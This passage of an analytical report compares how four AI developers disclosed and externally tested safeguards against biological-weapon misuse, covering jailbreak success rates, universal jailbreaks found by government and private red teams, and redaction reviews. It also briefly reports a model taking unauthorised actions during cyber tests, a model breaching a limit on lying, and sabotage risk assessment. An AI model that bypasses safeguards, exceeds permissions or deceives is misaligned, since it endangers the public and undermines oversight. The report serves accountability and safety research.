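Google DeepMind withholds the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse", but gives no reason for keeping the safety case private. It mentions at the end of the card that the safety case drew on red-teaming results, which it chose not to publish.

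xAI gives no reasons at all, although its card has a section headed "Transparency". There it explains that openness helps developers coordinate on safety, governments write sensible laws and the public keep up. The section then covers only how xAI trained the model and the fact that it publishes the system prompts of its consumer products.

The table shows how each developer handled seven items in the main documents for one release. Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a general reason for shortening a document, and that reason is counted for every detail the company evidently held back. Unless otherwise noted, "Absent" means that nothing shows whether the information exists.

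| Item | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Google DeepMind, Deep Think | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Summarised; details withheld with a reason | Summarised; details withheld with a reason | Withheld with a reason, apart from a short outline | Summarised, as a list of blocked steps in the framework |
| Classifier design | Published for the research version; summarised for the deployed one | Summarised; full policy text withheld with a reason | Absent | Absent, apart from the subjects covered |
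| Test questions | One published; the rest withheld with a reason | Summarised | Summarised | Summarised |
| Success rates | Published for automated tests and for older classifiers | Published for each layer; absent for the layers together | Absent, though red-teaming results exist | Published for refusals; absent for the filters |
| False positives | Published for one benchmark; absent for real use | Published for test sets; absent for real use | Absent for CBRN | Absent |
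| Monitoring and bans | Methods summarised; counts absent | Methods summarised; counts absent | Methods summarised; counts absent | Absent |
| Argument that this is enough | Published, with unmarked cuts | Summarised; full report withheld with a reason | Absent; the safety case exists | Absent; verdict only |

The four companies withheld different things, and the differences are evidence about their reasons. If a figure were dangerous to publish, careful companies would probably withhold it and careless ones would reveal it. But Anthropic, which wrote the most about the danger of helping attackers, also published the most on success rates.

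### Which secrets would help an attacker?

Developers have their strongest case for secrecy about the steps to making a weapon. OpenAI's internal list of critical steps, with notes on where AI helps most, would be close to a study plan for a novice. The names of the steps alone are much less dangerous. xAI published the steps that its filters should block, and OpenAI named the ways it expects people to attack its system, including spreading the work over several accounts and taking over other people's, but neither list explains how to grow a virus.

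Critics can reply that this secrecy hides the part of the argument that most needs checking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all concluded that an attacker needs prolonged help, but they based this premise on pathways that the public cannot examine. A virologist who read them might notice one where the premise fails. This is a good reason to show the pathways to a few qualified people, but not to publish them.

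Developers can also easily defend keeping weaknesses secret until they are patched. The Next Web reported that filters were missing on Anthropic's contractors' platforms. If Anthropic had disclosed this before fixing it, about 50,000 people would have learned that they had access to an unfiltered model. A company can still admit that a weakness exists without describing it, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5 before it had finished patching a jailbreak found by the UK's AI Security Institute. But it can't reasonably keep weaknesses secret indefinitely because some fix is always pending.

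That failure also bears on an inventory that Anthropic never published. In the safeguards report, Anthropic promised to list its deployed models "across different surfaces", meaning the products and platforms where people use them, and to check that it could still run real-time classifiers there. The gap on the contractors' platforms opened the same month. Perhaps Anthropic did not count those platforms as deployment, but an outsider with the inventory might have asked why they were missing or, if they were listed, whether anyone had checked them. A complete list of platforms with the filters marked "on" would have given attackers little, but they could have used an incomplete one to find the missing platform.

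The evidence on whether to hide how a classifier works is more mixed. OpenAI gave the UK institute the text of its policy and its monitors' written reasoning, and reported that this made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. OpenAI didn't test the same people without that access, so nobody knows how many of their seven universal attacks they would have found anyway. Its claim is plausible, though, because someone who knows exactly where the line falls between permitted and forbidden biology can write questions that stay just inside it.

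Anthropic published how it builds its classifiers, and in February 2026 it still knew of no public universal jailbreak. xAI went further with one safeguard by publishing the prompts it uses to instruct Grok what to refuse. Classifiers make mistakes, and knowing a classifier's design helps people find them. A classifier also has no key to keep secret, so it does not fully fit the long-held principle in cryptography that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. The sensible division is probably to publish the architecture and keep the exact policy text and the trained model private.

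Developers have two good reasons to withhold test questions. Some questions are dangerous, because a detailed question about a protocol reveals part of it. Questions also lose their value once developers can train on them, so Google keeps the questions for some of its safety tests even from the team that builds the model. Anthropic did print one question from its public challenge, about producing a chemical weapon as an aerosol, along with the kinds of detail that would earn marks. A sample like this lets readers judge how hard a test is. xAI's score of zero harmful answers would have been much easier to interpret if xAI had printed a few of the requests.

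### Block rates and bans

Withholding overall success rates is much harder to defend. The best argument for secrecy is that attackers would compare companies and choose the one with the weakest filters. A breakdown by subject could also show them which topics are least protected. But someone planning a poisoning may have learned more from Anthropic's footnote that its first classifiers covered only biological weapons than they would from any percentage.

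An attacker can measure how often a system lets dangerous requests through. If the rate is 5%, someone who sends 50 has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one succeed (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92), though he may have a few accounts banned. An honest researcher who does the same violates OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibit users from getting around its protections. Keeping the rate secret therefore mostly hides it from people who obey the rules.

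Three of the four developers have published such rates anyway, including xAI, which reported a 20% miss rate for its filter under attack. Google has not, and a general policy against publishing numbers can't be the reason, since the Deep Think card reports changes in ordinary content-safety scores to a tenth of a point.

A better objection to publishing block rates is that they mislead readers. OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of deliberately hard cases, while Grok refused nearly all openly criminal requests. Anyone who compared the two results would draw the wrong conclusion, and companies might respond by choosing easier tests. The remedy is to describe the test properly, as OpenAI did. Withholding the rates would remove the incentive to choose easy tests, but also any pressure to improve.

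In its 2025 report, Anthropic gave false-positive figures for one set of biology questions, but not the share of real biology questions that its release version blocked. False positives are harmless requests that a filter blocks, and figures on them are of almost no use to an attacker. Companies have a commercial motive to hide these figures, because customers may prefer a rival that refuses less. Biologists need them to choose a tool, and critics need them to judge whether a filter is strict or just inaccurate.

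Developers have serious reasons to hesitate over publishing a count of bans, but these are reasons to explain the number rather than withhold it. A low number could mean that few people attempted misuse or that the monitors missed them, and attackers might read it as a sign of lax policing. A high number might cause alarm even if most of those banned were curious students. Some cases may be with the police, but a six-month total identifies no one and reveals no method.

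The total also matters because the companies rely on bans when they argue that their safeguards are enough. OpenAI's card omits a more informative figure that its own framework suggests, the number of accounts a test attacker can open before anyone notices. Only OpenAI knows whether the users it bans soon return with new accounts.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on real misuse cases revealed more than a total would have. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, an outside expert from the Council on Strategic Risks, reviewed the report before its release and saw state-sponsored weapons developers in its findings. A company that can describe individual cases after expert review can hardly claim that publishing a count is too dangerous.

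### The commercial reason

Anthropic's first reason, protecting proprietary information, has nothing to do with attackers. A company that spends heavily on a training method has a legitimate interest in keeping rivals from copying it. But if a rival copies a better way to block weapons questions, everyone is safer, including the company that invented it. Anthropic addressed its activation report partly to other developers for this sort of reason. Commercial secrecy is therefore easier to justify for how Claude learns to write code than for how it refuses to discuss pathogens.

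One argument against requiring companies to share every improvement in their filters is that they would gain less from making those improvements, since a good filter that blocks few legitimate users is a selling point. That might apply to the expensive engineering that makes a classifier cheap to run, but it doesn't apply to the evidence that the filter works, which a company proud of its filter should want to publish.

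Developers most need to publish their argument that the safeguards are enough, since it connects all the other items. Google could have published as much of its argument as Anthropic did. In Google's defence, a convincing argument has to mention particular pathways and weaknesses, and what remained after the company removed those might have looked like bare assertion. But Anthropic's argument named no pathogen, and readers could still see which assumptions it depended on and, nine months later, which estimate had been too pessimistic.

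### Showing one outsider everything

A company can also let an independent reader see the full text and report on what was withheld from the public. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 with its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025), which covered sabotage rather than misuse. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the exercise as practice for duties the company might later have under its own policy.

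Anthropic cut text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would expose commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify this. It gave all the missing text to METR and to an internal team whose job is to challenge such arguments, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account by an Anthropic author, says METR could also request information directly from many parts of the company.

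Anthropic cut some material from the public version of its Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report. The cuts concerned how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance with the public interest was reasonable, and whether anything hidden mattered to METR's own disagreements with the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) calls the cuts relatively small and, on balance, justified. The public version marks where each cut falls, and METR confirmed that the marking was accurate, so readers know that nothing is missing elsewhere.

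The reviewers also found that the withheld material comparing Opus 4 with earlier and later models mattered to their conclusions, and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. Anthropic then added some information on the comparison to the public version. During the review, METR's objections fell from 17 minor and six significant to nine minor and three significant, partly because Anthropic had revised its text.

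METR reviewed Anthropic's cuts again in March 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, and was slightly more critical. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five cuts, each with a footnote giving the reason. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR wanted "operational security" added to the public-safety label, and thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside.

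This review also showed that checking redactions does not catch information left out of a report entirely. Anthropic had told METR various things in private that appeared nowhere in the report, and METR did not assess whether it should have included them. METR learned some of them only by asking questions, including that one of the experiments Anthropic cited had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at hiding sabotage than Anthropic had reported. This was reassuring about the model, but METR wrote that it slightly raised its expectation of undetected problems in other experiments.

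The same method would suit biological safeguards. An expert who had read Anthropic's unpublished threat models could tell the public whether they support the claim that a novice needs dozens of answers over weeks. This would test the assumption the whole argument depends on, without helping attackers.

Outsiders already know a good deal about the pathways, which weakens the objection that every extra reader might leak them. SecureBio advised Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on what to guard against, and Google worked with external partners. Those experts helped write the threat models, but nobody has asked them to say publicly whether the finished documents are sound.

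The reviewer's independence is a bigger difficulty, since the company decides whom to invite and what to show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider 2026 pilot in which companies could withdraw without anyone knowing, up to the point where they approved the use of their private information. They could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed such changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR called the arrangement an improvement on earlier ones, but said it was not designed to provide robust accountability.

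For biology, progress in 2026 was mostly in how Anthropic marks the text it removes. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic blacked out one of the routes by which an attacker might get help, so readers could at least see that something was there. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated AI research, but not its two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's new policy commits it only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public external reviews, the blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, although Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in that report.

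## What could outside testers check that readers could not?

METR could judge Anthropic's redactions because it had read the full text. In 2025, several outside groups also checked developers' claims by attacking their safeguards, before or soon after a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, are government bodies. FAR.AI and Gray Swan are private testers, and SecureBio supplied virologists. These groups saw much that readers could not, but most of what the public knows about their findings comes from the developers they were testing.

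### Testing the model or testing its safeguards

A capability test measures how much a model could help someone who wants to misuse it, usually with the safeguards off, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help from the product with its safeguards on. A model can have alarming results on one test and reassuring results on the other.

Developers use "red-teaming" for both tests of how useful a model is to an attacker and tests of its safeguards, which makes the two easy to confuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists "expert red teaming" among its biological tests, alongside virology tasks and the trial of acquiring a weapon. Those experts tested how useful the model was to an attacker, so their results don't show whether the classifiers work.

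SecureBio's work on ChatGPT agent was also mainly capability testing. According to OpenAI, eight SecureBio staff used a helpful-only version. Two virologists spent about ten hours with the agent, partly to learn which dangerous questions it would answer. That was the closest SecureBio came to testing safeguards, but a helpful-only model's willingness to answer is poor evidence of how the protected product would respond.

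Capability tests by outsiders are still valuable because they check whether safeguards are needed. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of testing, compares people without a scientific background who used leading models with a group that had only the internet. The people with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 7.9. If one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with a model. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, and the institute doesn't name the models. But the institute has no product to sell, and its finding supports the developers' decisions to add protections as a precaution.

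### OpenAI and the UK institute

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a post from 12 September, gives the fullest account of UK AISI's work on the company's biological safeguards. The institute began testing in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. It had access to helpful-only models, prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's policy text and the monitors' reasoning. OpenAI switched off individual protections so that the testers could probe the others separately. The two teams met about once a week.

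The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policy, or trained its classifiers further. Some weaknesses were in how OpenAI had configured the product, and testing the system end to end helped expose them. Readers could not have inferred those weaknesses from the scores in OpenAI's cards, which measure each layer on a prepared set of examples.

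OpenAI reports the institute's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger over these months. Towards the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This fits OpenAI's earlier claim that a real attacker would lose their account before finishing one.

That claim is plausible, but the institute did not test it, because OpenAI had switched off its banning system for the testers. The warnings did occur, but the ban is a prediction of how OpenAI's staff and software would have responded to them. OpenAI's two-day trial of account review gives the claim some support, but the trial did not cover an attacker who spreads the work over several accounts, or who develops a method on another company's model and then uses it on OpenAI's.

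The testers got through the safeguards on both products, but they had inside access, so their success is weaker evidence of how an ordinary attacker would do. If they had failed even with that much help, it would have been strong evidence that the safeguards are good. In its September post, five weeks after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI did not mention whether it had finished patching the attack that evaded every layer.

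The institute also found several ways to bypass GPT-5's own refusals without making the model less capable, although OpenAI says its monitor then flagged the answers. The monitor is therefore more important than the model's training scores suggest.

### Private testers and the American institute

FAR.AI is one of the few testers to have published its own judgement. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it wrote that GPT-5's new safeguards protect against CBRN misuse better than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. This judgement agrees with OpenAI's summary of FAR.AI's work. FAR.AI also wrote, about its work in general, that many of the problems it finds still have no technical solution.

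In Gray Swan's contest, people attacking GPT-5 were blocked about once every four messages. At that rate, someone who sent 100 such messages would be blocked about 25 times, which would give OpenAI ample warning to ban them, if it acts on those blocks.

From 5 September, after GPT‑5's release, OpenAI invited more outsiders to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh conversation (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). Researchers had to apply, whereas anyone could attempt Anthropic's public challenge in February.

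CAISI's role is less clear. OpenAI gave it early access to both products and writes that it evaluated GPT-5's biological and chemical capabilities as well as its safeguards. But OpenAI credits it with no specific finding on biological safeguards in either card. The CAISI work that OpenAI described in September concerned ordinary computer security. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over a user's session, and its attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work was useful, but a reader who sees "CAISI" and "red-teaming" in the same post could easily mistake it for a test of the biological filters.

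### Anthropic and both governments

Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day. Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release, and continued afterwards. They had models at every level of protection, from none to full, and could see the classifiers' scores during testing. Anthropic also gave them its safeguards reports, a list of known weaknesses and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests, so they probably read much of what it cut from the public report.

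Anthropic describes five of the testers' findings, three of which involved universal jailbreaks. It patched one set of weaknesses. Another finding led it to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have left similar attacks open. Two more findings led to better detection. The testers had produced the latest jailbreak with an automated system shortly before the post, and Anthropic was still using it to improve the safeguards.

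This list is frank, but it leaves out how many hours each attack took, which institute found it, and when. The date matters most for the flaw that led to the restructuring. Anthropic writes that the testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment. If they found this one after 22 May, Opus 4 went on sale with a structural weakness, but if they found it earlier, the testing worked as intended.

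In the same post, Anthropic credits the institutes with "pressure-testing our assumptions" and pointing out where its threat models may need more evidence. Government testers can draw on intelligence analysis for this that outside biologists lack. Anthropic doesn't say which assumptions the institutes questioned. In particular, readers can't tell whether they doubted the premise that a novice needs prolonged help.

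### Google and xAI

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind refers to its CBRN testers as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers don't even know how many there were. Google says these groups chose their own methods, that their results matched its own, and that they "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. The findings it summarises cover what the model could do for an attacker. Google calls them a baseline for judging how safety will improve as it adds more mitigations, which suggests that the evaluators tested a version without all of the model's protections. Google still hasn't published any results from the external red teams that attack its mitigations.

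The Grok 4 card cites outside testers only on hacking and reports no outside test of the filters for biological and chemical weapons. It mentions UK AISI only because xAI ran its own hacking test with the institute's free software. SecureBio helped with xAI's restricted questions, which is different from testing whether the filters block them. A year later, LatchBio's test of Grok 4.6 came much closer to an outside test of the filters.

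| Developer | Outsiders who tested the safeguards | What they had that users lack | What the developer reports they found | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4 and 4.1) | UK AISI, CAISI | Early classifiers, unprotected models, live scores, internal documents | Several universal jailbreaks; no count or hours | Mostly; the latest still in hand in September 2025 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT agent and GPT-5) | UK AISI, CAISI, FAR.AI, Gray Swan | For UK AISI: prototypes, policy text, monitors' reasoning, no bans | Seven universal attacks on the agent, one full bypass of GPT-5 | The seven, yes; the last "being patched" at launch |
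| Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | Unnamed external red teams | Not stated | No results on safeguards | Not stated |
| xAI (Grok 4) | None reported for biology or chemistry | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### What the UK institute published under its own name

UK AISI's trends report is the best independent evidence on how hard it is to get past the safeguards, but it does not identify the systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. For biological misuse, it compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

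Seven hours is a large improvement but still less than a working day, and it is well below the averages of 27 and 50 hours that successful attackers reported in Anthropic's tests. These figures show that the time depends heavily on who is attacking. They aren't evidence that any company's safeguards got weaker, because the systems, the questions and the testers' access may all have differed.

UK AISI's findings also weaken Anthropic's argument that jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The institute reports that its universal jailbreaks extracted prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It gives no scores for this, and warns alongside its comparison of the two systems that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or usable by a novice. Still, developers cannot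 rely on lower answer quality as a second defence against attackers this skilled.

Progress was uneven. In the latest round, some systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. It was often much easier to get answers to requests outside biology. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort a company puts into its defences. In a public contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack (R² = 0.097), so a newer, more capable model is not necessarily safer.

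The institute still considers safeguards useful. It argues that strong ones on the most capable systems can delay the day when dangerous help becomes cheap and widespread, giving governments and others time to prepare.

UK AISI does not name the systems that failed against basic jailbreaks, explaining that it wants to illustrate trends, not compare particular models or developers. It also has a practical reason, because its access is voluntary and a company that expects a bad public grade may stop offering it. Fear of helping attackers is a weaker reason to withhold the names, since anyone can try a widely available jailbreak on every chatbot.

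### Why a tester's silence is hard to read

In December 2024, the British and American institutes published joint results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which gave findings for each subject they had tested and linked to a longer technical report. They published no equivalent for the biological safeguards of 2025. On the day of the companies' posts, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* praised the access the institute had received and sent readers to the companies' websites for the findings. NIST did the same for CAISI.

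This is partly because of what the arrangements are for. When NIST announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned for the US institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Private feedback suits that purpose, at least until the company has fixed any problems found.

Neither company explained in its September post what its testers were free to publish. If a tester publishes nothing, readers cannot tell whether it found nothing, agreed to keep quiet, is waiting for a fix, or never looked at the subject.

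The last possibility is real because developers help choose the subjects. For ChatGPT agent, the two governments attacked the safeguards with biological queries that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI's policies defined what counted as misuse. This is a sensible way to measure whether a filter enforces its rules, and it spares the testers from inventing dangerous questions. But it cannot reveal a danger that the rules leave out, so a tester could truthfully report that the filter blocked every prohibited question even if the list omitted an important one.

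Testers also have limited time. FAR.AI tested ChatGPT agent for two weeks and GPT-5 for one. ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent began answering after one short step of reasoning, and it scored below o3 on the questions SecureBio was then trying. When this happens, testers may be measuring a fault that will be gone by launch.

METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 for dangers from the model acting on its own. It noted that if it had found serious risks, the best time to act would already have passed, because a company can use a model internally, and thieves can steal it, before release. Testing shortly before launch is less of a problem for misuse by customers, since customers don't yet have the model. METR's conclusions also relied on assurances from OpenAI about how it had trained GPT-5, which METR could request and review but not fully verify.

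### Less access in 2026

The arrangements are voluntary, so a company can also decline them. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern inside the British government and UK AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

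Anthropic allows only selected US organisations to use Mythos 5.1, but this does not explain the refusal by itself, since it restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let the institute test it. In those earlier cyber tests, with internet access on and some safeguards off, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations. The two events may be connected, but Ticong reports no stated reason for the decision.

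The refusal also matters for biology. Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Claude Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. A tester with both versions could measure how much dangerous help Fable's safeguards hold back. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has said whether UK researchers will get Mythos 5.1 later.

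## How did independent reviewers and scorecards grade the disclosures?

Most of the people who graded the four developers in 2025 had no special access and worked from published documents, sometimes adding a questionnaire or a public benchmark. Their grades therefore largely reflect what each company chose to disclose. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, made the most direct comparison of the biological safeguards when he reviewed all four developers in August.

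### One standard for four developers

Stein-Perlman begins by noting that a company can argue that a model is safe either because it lacks dangerous abilities or despite having them. The companies relied on the first argument until May 2025. When they switched to the second, their safeguards became "load-bearing", meaning that the case for release depends on the safeguards working.

In biology, he thinks the second argument needs two parts. The developer must keep extremists from getting help through its product and from stealing the model's weights. Good filters alone don't make a valid safety case, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without them. For the models of 2025, he considers Security Level 3 on RAND's five-level scale appropriate, since criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Real assurance would take Level 5, but he doesn't want even a careful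 company to adopt it alone and fall behind less careful ones. No developer passed on these terms.

| Developer | Misuse through the product | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, the best of the four, but not a full safety case | Adequate if the claims are true, though the exclusion of many insiders is dubious |
| OpenAI | Reasonable plan and decent evidence, but not a full safety case | Nothing substantive published; he guesses slightly above Level 2 |
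| Google DeepMind | Almost no information | Claim of Level 2 is credible, but that level is too low |
| xAI | Claims are dubious | Claim to stop non-state thieves is "very implausible" |

The security column shows how hard it is to grade candour. Stein-Perlman could criticise a specific exclusion in Anthropic's standard, but he had to guess about OpenAI. He still judged Anthropic's claim the stronger, whereas a grader who simply counted objections would have ranked OpenAI's higher.

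A few weeks earlier, before Google released Deep Think, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch had rated Google's work level with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. After the release, he complained that Google didn't even specify that it uses classifiers to block bad answers. He was correct, since the Deep Think card mentions only "interventions".

His verdict on xAI holds up less well. He objected that xAI had not explained what its "filters" were or how good they were. The first objection is a little unfair, since the Grok 4 card describes filters on users' requests and xAI's August framework lists the five steps they should block. The second is right, because xAI published no miss rates until November.

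Stein-Perlman also reported that Grok did not refuse direct requests about synthesising sarin, a nerve agent, but allowed that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow but effective. xAI's framework makes that explanation hard to accept, because one of its five steps is acquiring or making agents on official control lists, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists sarin. If Grok's answers were detailed, the filter missed something xAI had said it should catch. Stein-Perlman's review does not reproduce the answers, so readers can't tell whether they were detailed.

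He also doubted that the companies' protections were always on. That doubt looks better founded now than it did then, because Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractors' platforms at the time. He could not have known this from any document, and Anthropic apparently did not know it either.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest scorecard comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff compile evidence on each company, and a panel of outside experts awards grades from A+ to F in six domains. The institute converts these to the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0, and averages them.

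The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ (2.64), OpenAI a C (2.10), Google DeepMind a C- (1.76) and xAI a D (1.23). Six experts assigned the grades, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter (2025). The institute published the grades on 17 July, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, so they could not reflect OpenAI's first safeguards under the High threshold, the Deep Think card or anything xAI published about Grok 4.

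The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) is therefore much more relevant. Eight reviewers graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using evidence collected up to 8 November. Few of the indicators concern misuse safeguards directly.

| Domain | Indicators closest to misuse safeguards | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Trials of human uplift, outside testing before release, bug bounties | B | B | C+ | D |
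| Safety frameworks | "Risk treatment": planned safeguards and the assurance that they work | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | Benchmarks covering jailbreaks and bioweapon misuse; protection against removing safeguards by fine-tuning | C+ | C- | C | F |
| All six domains | | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.17) |

Risk treatment is one of four indicators in its domain, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. Suppose a reviewer weighted them equally, and a company went from describing no safeguards to describing exemplary ones, raising its risk treatment grade alone from an F to an A. Its domain score would rise by one point and its overall score by a sixth of a point, or 0.17. That is less than the 0.23 gap between OpenAI and Google, so the company could still fail to overtake its nearest rival.

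Some of the other indicators, such as those on watermarks, user privacy and rules for whistleblowers, have nothing to do with weapons. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing cover whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute had issued in October. The institute may reasonably ask companies to do both, but it has a stake in the responses it is grading.

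#### Which model got the grade

For risk assessment, the reviewers looked at each company's flagship model, and the institute chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They therefore assessed a Google model that the company had placed below its alert threshold, rather than Deep Think, for which Google had added protections.

The choice also led the institute to write that no company had conducted "Human Uplift Trials", which is wrong if taken literally. Anthropic had published a trial with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI had published one with ChatGPT agent in July. The institute presumably meant the flagship models, because it separately counted the absence of a trial in Anthropic's "latest risk-assessment cycle" as a deterioration.

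That criticism is fair as a point about transparency, because the measurement is missing. But a trial would not have changed Anthropic's decision, since its newer model had the ASL-3 protections anyway.

#### Honest answers as ammunition

The institute also sent companies 34 questions on subjects they rarely write about, such as outside testing and their internal use of models. All four developers replied to the winter survey, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not.

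Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that their outside evaluators face limits on what they can publish before a release. Google also said that it pays its evaluators. The institute recommended that Google make sure its evaluators are not "selectively chosen and compensated for". No other company received that advice, including the three that disclosed nothing in the survey.

Google's candour gave its critics material but probably did Google little harm. It earned a C+ for risk assessment, compared with Meta's D. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the admission lowered any of them. A company deciding how to answer the next survey would still notice the recommendation.

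The recommendations are also hard to compare because their wording doesn't reflect how much evidence each company had published. The institute asked Anthropic for "clearer evidence and documentation" that its safeguards reduce the risks they target, even though Anthropic had published the most evidence about them. It asked xAI for more basic things, such as broader coverage and assigned responsibilities.

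#### Does anyone test the safeguards?

The institute acknowledges the main limitation, which is that it cannot verify companies' claims. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A grade of B for risk assessment therefore mostly means that a company described reasonable work.

Reviewers wrote that the numerical thresholds in xAI's framework do not clearly influence deployment decisions. On paper, the 1-in-20 limit does influence them, but xAI had already released Grok Code Fast 1 in breach of its limit on lying, which supports the reviewers' criticism.

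Unlike the other domains, which rely on documents, the domain on current harms includes results from tests run on the models. The summer edition used robustness tests by the UK institute and Cisco, but these were one-off tests that nobody could repeat on the newest models. The organisers replaced them with benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which test for resistance to jailbreaks and bioweapon misuse, as well as deception, overconfidence and other behaviour.

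xAI received an F here, with a score of 0.57, and did exceptionally badly on a Stanford benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. This doesn't contradict the near-zero answer rates in xAI's August card, since the questions differ and the Stanford benchmark covers far more than weapons.

Even these benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model would withstand a determined attacker, because they use fixed questions and nobody spends hours looking for a new way past the safeguards. One of the index's reviewers advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", because the benchmarks are narrow and companies sometimes game them.

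### Grading the promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates companies on their safety frameworks, released new ratings on 17 July 2025, the same day as the summer index. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI applied 65 criteria, giving 0% where a framework did not mention a principle and 100% where the company had implemented it in an exemplary way. It rated no company better than "weak", with Anthropic scoring 35%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

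Anthropic and Google both scored lower than they had in SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. His criticism fits Google's framework, which makes no commitments to the public.

A rating of this kind measures what a company has committed to do. Anthropic's figures on how many jailbreaks its classifiers blocked are in its safeguards report, not its scaling policy, so they should have little effect on the rating. A company with a strict policy and useless filters could therefore score higher than one with a vague policy and excellent filters.

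The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators for its safety-frameworks domain, but its own panel did the grading. The panel gave Google 2.45, close behind Anthropic (2.65) and OpenAI (2.55) and well ahead of xAI (1.50), whereas SaferAI had rated Google 15 percentage points behind Anthropic and two points ahead of xAI.

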